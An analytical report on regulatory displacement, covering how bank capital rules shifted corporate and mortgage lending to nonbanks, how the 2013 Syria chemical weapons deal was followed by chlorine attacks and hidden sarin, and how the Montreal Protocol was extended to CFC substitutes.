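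Governments agreed on firm numbers for banks but only asked for recommendations on the rest of the financial sector, probably in part because of the institutions they already had. The Basel Committee, which central banks created in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed, had already written two sets of capital rules that supervisors could quickly tighten. The equivalent committees for securities firms and insurers came later. The report attributes the delay partly to the lack of a crisis in those sectors that would have forced countries to cooperate, and partly to the number of agencies involved. A single capital ratio would also make little sense for both a pension fund and a hedge fund.

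The G20 meant this gap to be temporary, unlike the 1963 exemption for underground nuclear tests, and planned to deal with it later through a slower process.

### Company loans that banks sold

In *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (2021), Irani, Iyer and colleagues studied American *syndicated* loans, which are large loans that several lenders share. Nonbanks' share of syndicated term loans, which the borrower receives all at once, rose from about 20 percent in 1993 to 70 percent in 2014. The growth sped up between 2002 and 2006, before the crisis, and any effect of Basel III is hard to see on a chart of the whole period. By 2002 the largest nonbank holders were collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which buy many loans and sell investors claims on the repayments.

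Irani and colleagues used a confidential regulatory register that records each lender's yearly stake in shared loans above $20 million. They could therefore compare banks that held pieces of the same loan at the same time, so differences in loan quality could not explain which banks sold. Banks with less capital sold more often, especially when markets were tense. When the banks in a syndicate had capital ratios 2.1 percentage points lower, the nonbank share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 23.1 percent.

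Banks with thin capital may differ from other banks in ways the register doesn't capture, so the study also uses a regulatory shock. In June 2012, American regulators proposed their own version of Basel III, which differed from the international text in ways that banks had not expected. The proposal was especially harsh on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to a fee for collecting other lenders' mortgage payments. Banks could previously count these rights for up to 50 percent of their common equity, and the proposal cut that to 10 percent. Banks that relied heavily on these rights therefore faced a larger capital shortfall than others, for reasons unrelated to their company loans.

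In the quarter after the proposal to raise capital requirements, the banks it affected sold more of their company loans. A one-point increase in the requirement raised the chance that a bank would sell a given loan share by about 0.4 percentage points, a noticeable change from the average of 2.5 percent. The same test found no effect in the quarter before the proposal, which is good evidence that the rule itself led banks to sell loans.

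The size of the effect is less clear. Irani and colleagues write that the one-point increase raised the nonbank share of a syndicate by 9.5 percentage points, but this figure looks about a hundred times too large. The coefficient behind it is 0.095, and they measure both capital and the nonbank share as fractions, so a one-point increase would raise the nonbank share by about a tenth of a point. A 9.5-point rise would also be hard to reconcile with a 0.4-point change in the chance of a sale. Their other measure also shows a modest effect, with the nonbank share rising 0.6 points more in syndicates whose banks were heavily exposed to mortgage servicing rights than in other syndicates. These effects cover one quarter, and banks had years to adjust, so the total was probably larger.

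For loans that banks sell, the displacement rate, L, is 1 by construction, because each dollar of loans that leaves the banks as a group appears on the books of a nonbank. When an American bank sold its piece of a term loan to a single buyer between 2002 and 2014, the buyer was a nonbank about two thirds of the time. For credit lines, 92 percent of buyers were other banks, because a lender that promises cash on demand needs ready access to it. L can be lower for new loans, since a company that a bank turns down may get no loan at all. Irani and colleagues cite an estimate that a one-point increase in requirements slowed the growth of a bank's business lending by 1.4 percentage points, but some of the lost lending will have gone to nonbanks.

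### The leveraged lending guidance

The clearest case of displacement followed a narrower measure, the guidance on *leveraged loans* that three American agencies, including the Federal Reserve, issued in March 2013. Leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have heavy debts, often because an investment firm has borrowed to buy them. The guidance asked banks to be more careful about how much debt a borrower could carry. Formally, it stated what supervisors expected and was not a binding rule.

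Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that banks cut back on leveraged lending only after supervisors issued clarifications in late 2014. The cuts came mainly from the large banks that supervisors watched most closely, and the lending migrated to nonbanks. The timing of the cuts and the banks that made them both suggest that supervision displaced the lending. If new technology or a growing appetite for risky loans had caused the shift, there would be little reason for the cuts to follow the clarifications or to be concentrated at the most closely supervised banks.

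Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. If nonbanks' policies were no laxer, the loans were about as risky as before, and the main change was in who would bear the losses. But the researchers did find that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the extra leveraged lending. Banks may therefore have funded some of the loans that their supervisors had discouraged them from making.

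### Mortgages and online lenders

Technology had a larger role in mortgages. Shadow banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online lenders grew especially fast. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effects of regulation and technology in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*.

Four burdens weighed more heavily on banks in some places than in others: higher capital requirements, harsher treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks retreated most where these burdens were heaviest, as expected if regulation mattered. Shadow banks filled part of the gap, so L is between 0 and 1, lower than for syndicated loans that banks sold.

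A model of the mortgage market attributes roughly 60 percent of the growth of shadow banks to regulation and 30 percent to technology, which this report calls displacement and drift. In an earlier version, Buchak and colleagues (2017) put the shares at about 55 and 35 percent, so the figures depend somewhat on the model's design, though regulation has the larger share in both.

Attributing even 55 percent of the growth to the international agreement would overstate its effect, because the G20 did not require the lawsuits or the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision. Most of the growth probably came from burdens on banks, including Basel III, and about a third would probably have happened without them.

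In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) later found that shadow banks replace banks in mortgages that are easy to sell on, but have much more trouble with loans that the lender must keep and fund itself. Credit lines show a similar pattern. Lending moved out of banks mainly where other lenders could fund it, which helps explain why a rule that applied to all bank lending displaced some kinds much more than others.

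### How the risk came back to the banks

A nonbank that borrows from a bank passes some of its risk back to the bank. Suppose a fund raises $50 from investors, borrows $50 from a bank and lends the $100 to a company. If the company repays only $70, the investors lose $30 and the bank gets all its money back. The bank loses money only if the company repays less than $50. It has less money at stake and is better protected than if it had lent the company the $100 itself.

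Capital rules encourage banks to lend to private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with companies, instead of lending to companies themselves. In the speech *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, points out that banks get more favourable treatment for lending to these funds than for lending directly to creditworthy companies. Suppose that the capital requirement is 10 percent and that the rules count a company loan in full but a well-protected loan to a fund at 20 percent. The bank then needs $10 of capital to lend the company $100, but only $1 to lend the fund $50.

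This can be a reasonable arrangement for the bank in terms of credit losses alone, because the fund's investors absorb the first $50 of losses. Bowman says that these bank loans generally appear to have good collateral and that losses would have to be abnormally high to endanger the banks. Liquidity is a bigger concern. Nonbanks often rely on credit lines from banks, and Irani and colleagues note that a bank may demand more collateral or decline to renew a line just when the nonbank is short of cash. The fund then has to sell loans or stop lending. If many funds draw on their lines at once, the banks have to supply the cash.

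Supervisors can't see these links well. Bowman says bank lending to nonbank financial firms grew faster over the past decade than any other category of bank lending. But banks report much of it under a single code that doesn't distinguish among hedge funds, private equity, private credit and several other kinds of vehicle. American Banker's *Lawmakers press bank regulators on private credit risks* quotes her telling Congress in June 2026 that it had been "very difficult" to understand where the money was flowing. Her confidence about collateral is therefore based on incomplete data.

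### Nonbank loans in the 2008 crisis

The best evidence on how displaced lending behaves under stress predates the displacement that Basel III caused. Irani and colleagues tracked 6,439 outstanding loans from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008. Companies whose loans had more nonbank funding lost more credit and did not replace it with other syndicated loans.

The effect of nonbank funding depended on the type of nonbank. Irani and colleagues called a lender's funding unstable if its backers could withdraw quickly, as with broker-dealers and hedge funds, and stable if they could not, as with insurers and pension funds. An extra ten percentage points of unstable funding made a loan 4.2 percentage points more likely to have disappeared from the register by the end of 2008. Two thirds of all the loans disappeared over that period, so the effect was not very large. Stable nonbank funding had no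 such effect.

Loan prices also fell further where the nonbank share was higher. In a smaller group of 116 traded loans, the average price dropped by 8.8 percentage points between 2007 and 2008, and a nonbank share one standard deviation higher accounted for about a fifth of that drop. Listed companies with more nonbank funding before the crisis also had weaker growth in jobs and assets during it, though the evidence for this is statistically weak.

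The finding about stable lenders deserves caution. Insurers and pension funds held only 0.6 percent of the average loan and the unstable lenders held 2 percent, out of a nonbank total of 14 percent. Most of the remaining nonbank share belonged to lenders in neither group, including CLOs, by then the largest nonbank investors in term loans. Because lenders were not assigned to loans at random, Irani and colleagues can't rule out that nonbanks picked weaker borrowers, though they found no sign of it. They draw no conclusion about whether nonbank lending is good or bad for the economy overall.

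### Whether long-term money bears losses better

Defenders of private credit argue that some of this lending is safer outside the banks. A bank funds long loans with deposits that people can withdraw at short notice, so a rumour can bring it down. A fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years cannot suffer a run, and if its loans go bad, the losses fall on those investors rather than on taxpayers. Bowman makes this case for the riskier loans, which she says funds can finance with more stable money and less borrowing. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* goes further, arguing that regulation should stop the most important institutions from failing and raising no objection if others make the risky loans. It reports that British regulators were relieved when foreign banks, rather than British ones, financed the Canary Wharf office development in London.

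The argument is sound for money that investors really cannot withdraw, in which case r in the formula 1 − L × r is well below 1. If L is 0.8 and r is 0.25, moving the loans removes 80 percent of the harm they threatened at the banks. If L is still 0.8 but the loans go to lenders that face sudden withdrawals and r is 1.5, harm rises by 20 percent. The displacement is the same size in both cases, and the results differ because of how the new lenders fund themselves.

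Pension funds and insurers supply much of private credit's money on long terms. But some business development companies, American investment companies that lend mostly to smaller firms, sell shares to the public and offer limited rights to cash them in. According to Bowman, disappointing returns and losses led to a wave of withdrawals, concentrated in those companies. Limiting withdrawals is better than having no limit because it slows a run, but it also gives investors who know about the limit a reason to ask for their money early.

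Governments also seem unlikely to let large nonbanks fail. The collapse of the British property market in 1973 brought down many "fringe banks" that had operated outside the main controls. The Bank of England organised a rescue, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks. American authorities supported money market funds in 2008 and again in March 2020, though these funds are not banks and had no deposit insurance. If investors expect a rescue, the public still carries part of the risk, even though no one has had to hold capital against it.

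The formula also leaves out Basel III's main benefit, which is that loans that stay in the banks become safer because more shareholders' money stands behind them. By contrast, any test that a government still carries out does as much harm as before. Even if L were 1 for every loan that left, the banks would be less likely to fail than in 2008. Total harm has therefore probably fallen, though more because of the loans that stayed than because of those that moved. The new lenders have not yet been through a crisis on the scale of 2008.

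### Bringing lending back

The United States is now loosening bank rules to try to reverse some of the displacement. In December 2025 American regulators withdrew the leveraged lending guidance. Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says Banks Need 'Flexibility' to Compete With Non-Banks* (2026) describes a broader easing of post-crisis rules, after bankers complained that regulation was sidelining them while private credit grew. In March 2026 the agencies proposed counting loans to companies that a bank considers investment grade at 65 percent of their value instead of 100 percent. With a 10 percent capital requirement, a bank would need $6.50 of capital for a $100 loan instead of $10.

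In a May 2026 speech, Bowman said that banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025. She said there was "no mystery" about the cause and blamed post-crisis requirements, which in her view had become excessive relative to the risk. She was arguing for lighter bank rules, so her explanation warrants more caution than her figures.

The fall is real, but Bowman doesn't estimate what would have happened without the rules. She cites Irani and colleagues, whose data show nonbanks gaining market share well before Basel III. She also puts private credit at about $1.4 trillion, or only 10 percent of American corporate borrowing. Unless the two percentages refer to very different totals, private credit can't account for all of a 19-point fall. Business development companies make most of their loans at interest margins of four percentage points or more, while large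 banks make most of theirs at two or less. Many of the business development companies' borrowers were probably never typical bank customers, so part of the growth is new lending or drift.

Loosening the rules can bring back to banks only the lending that the rules drove away. If regulation and technology explain similar shares of nonbanks' growth in mortgages and in company loans, a substantial minority of that growth would remain. Banks would meanwhile hold less capital against all the investment-grade loans they already have.

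Global figures don't show how much activity has moved either. The Financial Stability Board's annual monitoring puts nonbanks at roughly half of the world's financial assets, but that total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary share funds, many of which do little that resembles banking. It also doesn't separate out the activity that moved to nonbanks because of bank rules.

American Banker reports that by 2026 banks had tightened their standards for nonbank borrowers because of doubts about underwriting and collateral, after two auto lenders backed by private credit went bankrupt in 2025. To fill gaps in its data, the Federal Reserve plans to require the largest banks to report the assets, income and borrowing of the nonbanks they lend to. This would let supervisors track risk among nonbanks without applying bank capital rules to them.

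## Chlorine attacks after the 2013 deal on Syria's chemical weapons

Under an agreement made in September 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. By the following spring, its forces were attacking towns with chlorine, an industrial chemical that had stayed in the country. These attacks were illegal, whereas underground nuclear tests and nonbank loans were lawful alternatives to what governments had restricted.

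### From the Ghouta attack to resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013, in the third year of Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people outside Damascus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. Most of the dead lived in Ghouta, a rebel-held area. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and after the attack he prepared air strikes. Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels.

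On 9 September, Obama postponed the strikes. Five days later the American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, announced a plan in Geneva after nearly three days of talks, according to DW's *Deal struck on Syrian weapons* (2013). Their *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) gave Syria a week to list its weapons and set the first half of 2014 as the deadline for eliminating them. The plan covered chemical agents and their ingredients, munitions, and the equipment for making and filling them. The two governments promised to settle the remaining details as soon as possible because "time is of the essence".

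Syria also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, turned the framework into a detailed order. On 27 September the UN Security Council (2013) unanimously made that order binding in resolution 2118. If Syria did not comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which permits sanctions and military force. But the resolution did not specify the measures, so the Council would have to agree on them later, and Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto.

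Syria declared a larger chemical weapons stockpile than outsiders had expected. In January 2013 the head of the OPCW had estimated it at about 1,000 tonnes, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Other countries removed and destroyed 1,308 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association. This material left Syria by mid-2014, during the war, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all of it had been destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

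### A ban that covered chlorine and a removal plan that did not

The Convention lists particular chemicals, including sarin and mustard gas, that members must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine isn't listed, but the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*, and it prevents a government from escaping the ban by choosing an unlisted chemical. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, for example, but it becomes a chemical weapon once an army sets it aside for an attack.

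The OPCW's 2013 order required Syria to declare its chemical weapons "as defined in" the Chemical Weapons Convention, which included any chlorine that the army kept for attacks. WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says* reports that chlorine "wasn't part of the deal" because of its peaceful uses. The removal of Syria's chemical weapons did leave out chlorine, but chlorine attacks would still violate the Convention, as the US State Department said in 2014.

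Removing chlorine would have been much harder than banning its use as a weapon. Sarin has no ordinary civilian use, so inspectors could count it and ship it out. But Syrians needed chlorine to purify water, and inspectors could not tell from a cylinder's contents whether its owner intended to use it as a weapon. Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) point out in *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, that Assad's forces could easily continue and even expand chlorine attacks while surrendering most of their other chemical weapons.

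Neither the framework nor resolution 2118 mentions chlorine, and neither text shows whether Kerry and Lavrov expected Syria to use it. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, so the two men almost certainly knew of the gap, at least in general terms. With more time in Geneva, they might have required Syria to account for its chlorine supplies, but they would not have eliminated chlorine from the country.

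The distinction between displacement and a breach is hard to apply here. Every chlorine attack breached the Convention, but switching to chlorine was also displacement, because the removal plan took away some other chemicals and left chlorine. Governments could not close this gap by widening a ban, as they could for nuclear tests or bank loans, because the existing ban already covered chlorine attacks. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council mentioned chlorine by name when it told Syria to declare, within 90 days, any chlorine that it was not keeping for permitted purposes, but Syria did not comply.

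### What the official investigators found

In April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Hama province, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether attacks had happened, but not who was responsible. By late 2024 it had examined 74 cases and concluded that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, in 20 of them. Arab48's *نظام الأسد استخدم أسلحة كيميائية بعدما ادعى إخراجها من سورية* (2024), an Arabic news report, lists 14 cases of chlorine, three of sarin and three of mustard gas.

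In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed government forces for both chlorine and sarin attacks. Russia vetoed its renewal, and it closed in November 2017. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, voted to set up their own identification team. That team held the Syrian air force responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks on the village of al-Lataminah in March 2017 and for a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018. It also blamed government forces for the chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people. It attributed one attack, on the town of Marea in 2015, to the Islamic State group.

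A separate UN war crimes inquiry also concluded that government forces had used both chemicals, according to Reporter.gr's *OPCW-Συρία*, a Greek summary of Reuters reporting. Assad's government and Russia always denied this.

### How many attacks there were

Schneider and Lütkefend counted far more attacks than the official bodies examined. They collected 498 reports of attacks from December 2012 to April 2018 and accepted 336, attributing about 98 percent of these to the government and the rest to the Islamic State. Roughly nine tenths of the accepted attacks involved chlorine. They accepted an attack if at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones supported it. By May 2020 they had accepted 349 of 519 reports (Lütkefend and Schneider 2020, *Methodology*).

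The researchers could not visit the sites and kept no physical samples. Much of their evidence came from doctors and rescue workers in areas held by Assad's opponents, which could introduce bias, though they compared these records with one another and with UN and OPCW findings. They admit that judging a source is "at times subjective". They also suspect the true number of attacks is higher, because few people in the first years of the war knew how to recognise or document a chemical attack. The count is a poor measure of scale, since it includes a cylinder that injures nobody and a salvo that kills hundreds as one attack each.

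Schneider and Lütkefend found that about 90 percent of the attacks came after August 2013, but so did about seven eighths of the period they studied. Their figures imply roughly 34 attacks in the eight months up to Ghouta and 302 in the 56 months after it, an increase from about 4.2 a month to 5.4. Better reporting could explain some or all of that increase, so although the attacks certainly continued, the count is weak evidence that they became more frequent.

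The timing also makes it hard to say how many chlorine attacks the deal caused. The first large wave came in the spring of 2014, while Syria was handing over its declared stockpile. But government forces were then struggling to stop a rebel offensive in Hama, and later waves coincided with major battles too. Some of the chlorine attacks would probably have happened even if Syria had kept its sarin. The threat of American strikes may also have done more to discourage sarin use than the removal of the stockpile, but their effects can't be separated because the two came together.

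### Sarin that Syria had not declared

Syria used sarin again in 2017, three years after giving up its declared chemicals. It carried out attacks on al-Lataminah in March and one on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. Assad's forces must have kept back sarin or its ingredients in 2013, or made more later. Either would be concealment, which means secretly continuing to do what a rule forbids, and a better list of chemicals would not have prevented it.

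Inspectors had suspected something of the kind since 2014. By 2021 Syria had amended its original declaration 17 times as investigators discovered omissions, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That April, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country. The inspectors raised 26 questions about the declaration and resolved only seven. An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that the government had played "cat and mouse" with them.

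Chlorine and sarin therefore exposed different weaknesses in the deal. Unannounced inspections and access to documents might have revealed hidden sarin. They would have been much less useful against chlorine, which the government could keep openly for water treatment and later use as a weapon.

### What inspectors have found since the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors in. Assad's officials had declared 26 sites. In *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the OPCW's head reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 his inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and found a chemical warfare agent in decaying barrels underground. At several undeclared sites they found dozens of bombs and rockets made for chemical weapons. In a statement quoted in Arab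 News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, he said the find confirmed that the old government had "withheld information" and tried to mislead the OPCW.

In June Syria declared another production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, and some empty munitions. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting, records the American delegate saying that some of the recovered munitions resembled those used at Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of dragging the matter out for political reasons.

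The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, but nobody yet knows how much Assad hid. The 19 open questions still involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. UN News' *Syria* reports that after the May discovery, France's delegate said inspectors were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme. In early November, inspectors identified what was probably more production or weapons equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

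### Deaths and the size of the arsenal

Doctors and rescue workers counted 188 deaths directly caused by chlorine over the whole war, according to Schneider and Lütkefend. The Ghouta attack killed about 1,400 people in one day, more than seven times as many. Even if the deal caused all the chlorine deaths, it would have saved lives overall by preventing one sarin attack a seventh as deadly as Ghouta. If it prevented one as deadly as Ghouta, L × r is 188 divided by 1,400, or about 0.13, and the deal removed about 87 percent of the harm.

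It is uncertain whether removing the stockpile prevented another attack like the one in Ghouta. The threat of air strikes might have been enough to deter one. But Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017, and with the full stockpile they could have used it on a much larger scale. The removal also kept 1,308 tonnes of material out of reach of the Islamic State, which seized large parts of Syria in 2014 and used chemical weapons itself. The part of the stockpile that Assad hid reduces this benefit but doesn't cancel it, unless he kept about as much as he gave up, and nothing found so far suggests that he did.

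Death counts understate the harm from chlorine. The gas injured more than 5,000 people and made basements unsafe as shelters from conventional bombing. Schneider and Lütkefend found that government forces often gassed towns far behind the front lines, and they conclude that the attacks were meant to make life in rebel areas unbearable. They think the attacks achieved this together with sieges and conventional bombs, which killed far more people. Any estimate of the harm that the deal removed therefore covers only a small part of what Syrian civilians suffered.

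### Whether the deal made chlorine seem tolerable

The argument against the deal is that it drew attention to Syria's stockpile and away from the use of gas. In September 2013 the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* called Assad's chemical weapons "an enormous liability that cannot be used". But his government used chlorine within months and sarin within four years. Schneider and Lütkefend suggest that chlorine appealed to the government partly because it kills fewer people and so attracts less attention abroad.

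Other governments seem to have punished Syria because of the number of dead and the pictures of them, rather than the use of a banned weapon. The United States launched no strikes over chlorine in 2014, 2015 or 2016. It bombed a Syrian airbase in April 2017, after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 227 chlorine attacks between the Ghouta attack and the 2018 strikes.

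The agreement did not make chlorine attacks acceptable, since Resolution 2118 forbade them and committed the Security Council to imposing measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter in response. The Council never imposed those measures, and Russia's veto would have blocked them whatever the 2013 texts had included. Without the deal, Assad would have had his whole sarin stockpile as well as chlorine. The strongest criticism of the deal is that governments could cite the tonnage of chemicals destroyed as a success while the attacks continued, which may have made them less willing to act. That is plausible, though the effect is hard to separate from their general reluctance to enter the war. On balance, the deal probably reduced deaths from gas, but the failure to punish chlorine attacks weakened the ban on chemical weapons.

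Syria itself may now punish those responsible. In September 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the new government was preparing the first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons.

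## Ozone-depleting chemicals: an agreement that was widened to cover the substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers switched to substitutes, as the treaty's negotiators had hoped, but the substitutes also caused harm, so governments extended the treaty to cover them. Governments added the first family of substitutes five years after the original agreement and the second after 29 years. Both additions were quicker than the move from a partial to a comprehensive nuclear test ban, which took 33 years.

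The first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone, as SciTechDaily's *This Year's Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025) explains. With less ozone overhead, skin cancer and cataracts become more common and crops suffer.

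### The ozone hole and the first list of chemicals

Scientists warned about CFCs in the early 1970s. The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, provided for joint research and monitoring but required no cuts, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. This "ozone hole" frightened people in a way the earlier forecasts had not.

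Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The ozone hole increased political pressure for a deal, but its direct effect on the talks is less clear. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that negotiators largely set it aside because nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica when delegates signed.

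The first list contained only five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s but only had to freeze their use of halons. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period during which they could increase their use. The list omitted several other chemicals known to destroy ozone, such as the solvent carbon tetrachloride.

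Once the Antarctic measurements were in, governments quickly tightened the agreement. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and another solvent to the list of controlled chemicals. In Copenhagen two years later they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

The first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, which makes them break down sooner, so less of their chlorine reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine and don't damage ozone, but they trap a lot of heat. The table gives a common refrigerant from each family, with the values for harm per tonne given in the treaty's annexes.

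| Family | Example | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per tonne over 100 years (CO2 = 1) | Agreement to cover it | Years after 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | 1987 | 0 |
| HCFCs | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | 1992 | 5 |
| HFCs | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | 2016 | 29 |

Each substitute depleted less ozone and caused less warming per tonne than the chemical it replaced. In the formula 1 − L × r, r for ozone is 0.055 when HCFC-22 replaces CFC-12. Even if a tonne of HCFC-22 had replaced each tonne of CFC-12 given up (L = 1), the switch would have removed almost 95 percent of the ozone damage. For warming, r is about 0.13 when HFC-134a replaces CFC-12, so the same assumption gives a reduction of about 87 percent.

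L was much lower than 1, at least at first. The IPCC estimated in 2001 that HCFCs and HFCs had replaced only about a fifth of the CFCs the world would otherwise have used. Companies had plugged leaks or switched to ammonia, hydrocarbons or water-based cleaning. That estimate predates most of the boom in air conditioning in developing countries, so L has probably risen since. But without the treaty, the machines sold in that boom would have run on CFCs and done far more harm.

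The treaty was therefore already a success for the climate when governments turned to HFCs, but replacing HFCs with refrigerants that cause less warming could still avoid a large harm. IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, cites estimates that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050 and the HFC limits another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100.

Negotiators in 1987 knew that companies would turn to other fluorocarbons, and many saw HCFCs as the quickest way to stop using CFCs. This gap was useful because, if the first treaty had also banned HCFCs, factories would have had fewer replacements ready and governments would probably have agreed only to slower cuts.

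It's harder to defend how long the gap stayed open. Limits on HCFCs began in 1996 for industrial countries but only in 2013 for developing ones. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) sets out Rwanda's schedule, which follows the usual steps for a developing country: cuts of 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, with a phase-out in 2030. After that, developing countries may still use a small amount until 2040 to service old equipment.

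The parties took even longer to cover HFCs. These were on sale by the early 1990s, and in 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed covering them, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Some governments objected that a treaty about ozone was the wrong place for a gas that doesn't harm ozone. The parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. India must freeze its HFC use in 2028 and make its first cut, of 10 percent, in 2032. In 2047 its limit falls to 85 percent below the baseline, and some use may continue after that.

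The next substitutes are already on the market, and they too have critics. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that campaigners link fluorinated refrigerants to pollution from PFAS, the "forever chemicals", and want the treaty's members to act on it.

### How the parties tighten and widen the treaty

The Protocol has two procedures for change. An *adjustment* alters the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it takes effect for every party without new ratification. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, provided that it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The adjustment then also binds the governments that voted against it. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus. Adjustments were enough to change the target for CFCs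 from halving their use to ending it, and then to move the deadline from 2000 to 1996. In 2007 another adjustment brought the end of HCFCs in developing countries forward by ten years.

An *amendment* adds new chemicals or new kinds of duty, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. By November 2025, 197 parties had ratified each of the earlier amendments and 169 had ratified Kigali. The fast procedure can therefore restrict a covered chemical further, but restricting an uncovered substitute always requires the slow amendment procedure. Even that procedure is more open than the test ban's, which let any of the three original powers block an amendment for everybody.

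The question comes up again at regular reviews, whether or not there has been a new scare. At least every four years, a panel of scientists must assess the state of the ozone layer, and a separate panel reports on technology and costs. Delegates who want to restrict a substitute therefore don't first have to persuade their governments to commission a study. For the 2026 science assessment, NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists two rounds of drafts, an outside review in April and a meeting in Geneva in July to settle the summary.

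Developing countries also needed a reason to give up cheap chemicals. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after securing the fund. If they had stayed out, CFC production could have kept growing in the two most populous countries.

The fund has recently become a weak point. It received just under $1 billion for 2024–2026, its largest sum yet. According to allAfrica, the technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments settled on $695 million in November 2026. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure. American delegates had argued the year before that the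 2024–2026 sum was too high, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The treaty prevented companies from moving CFC production to a country that had not signed and shipping the product back. From 1990, parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to non-parties. The restrictions later extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt only if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

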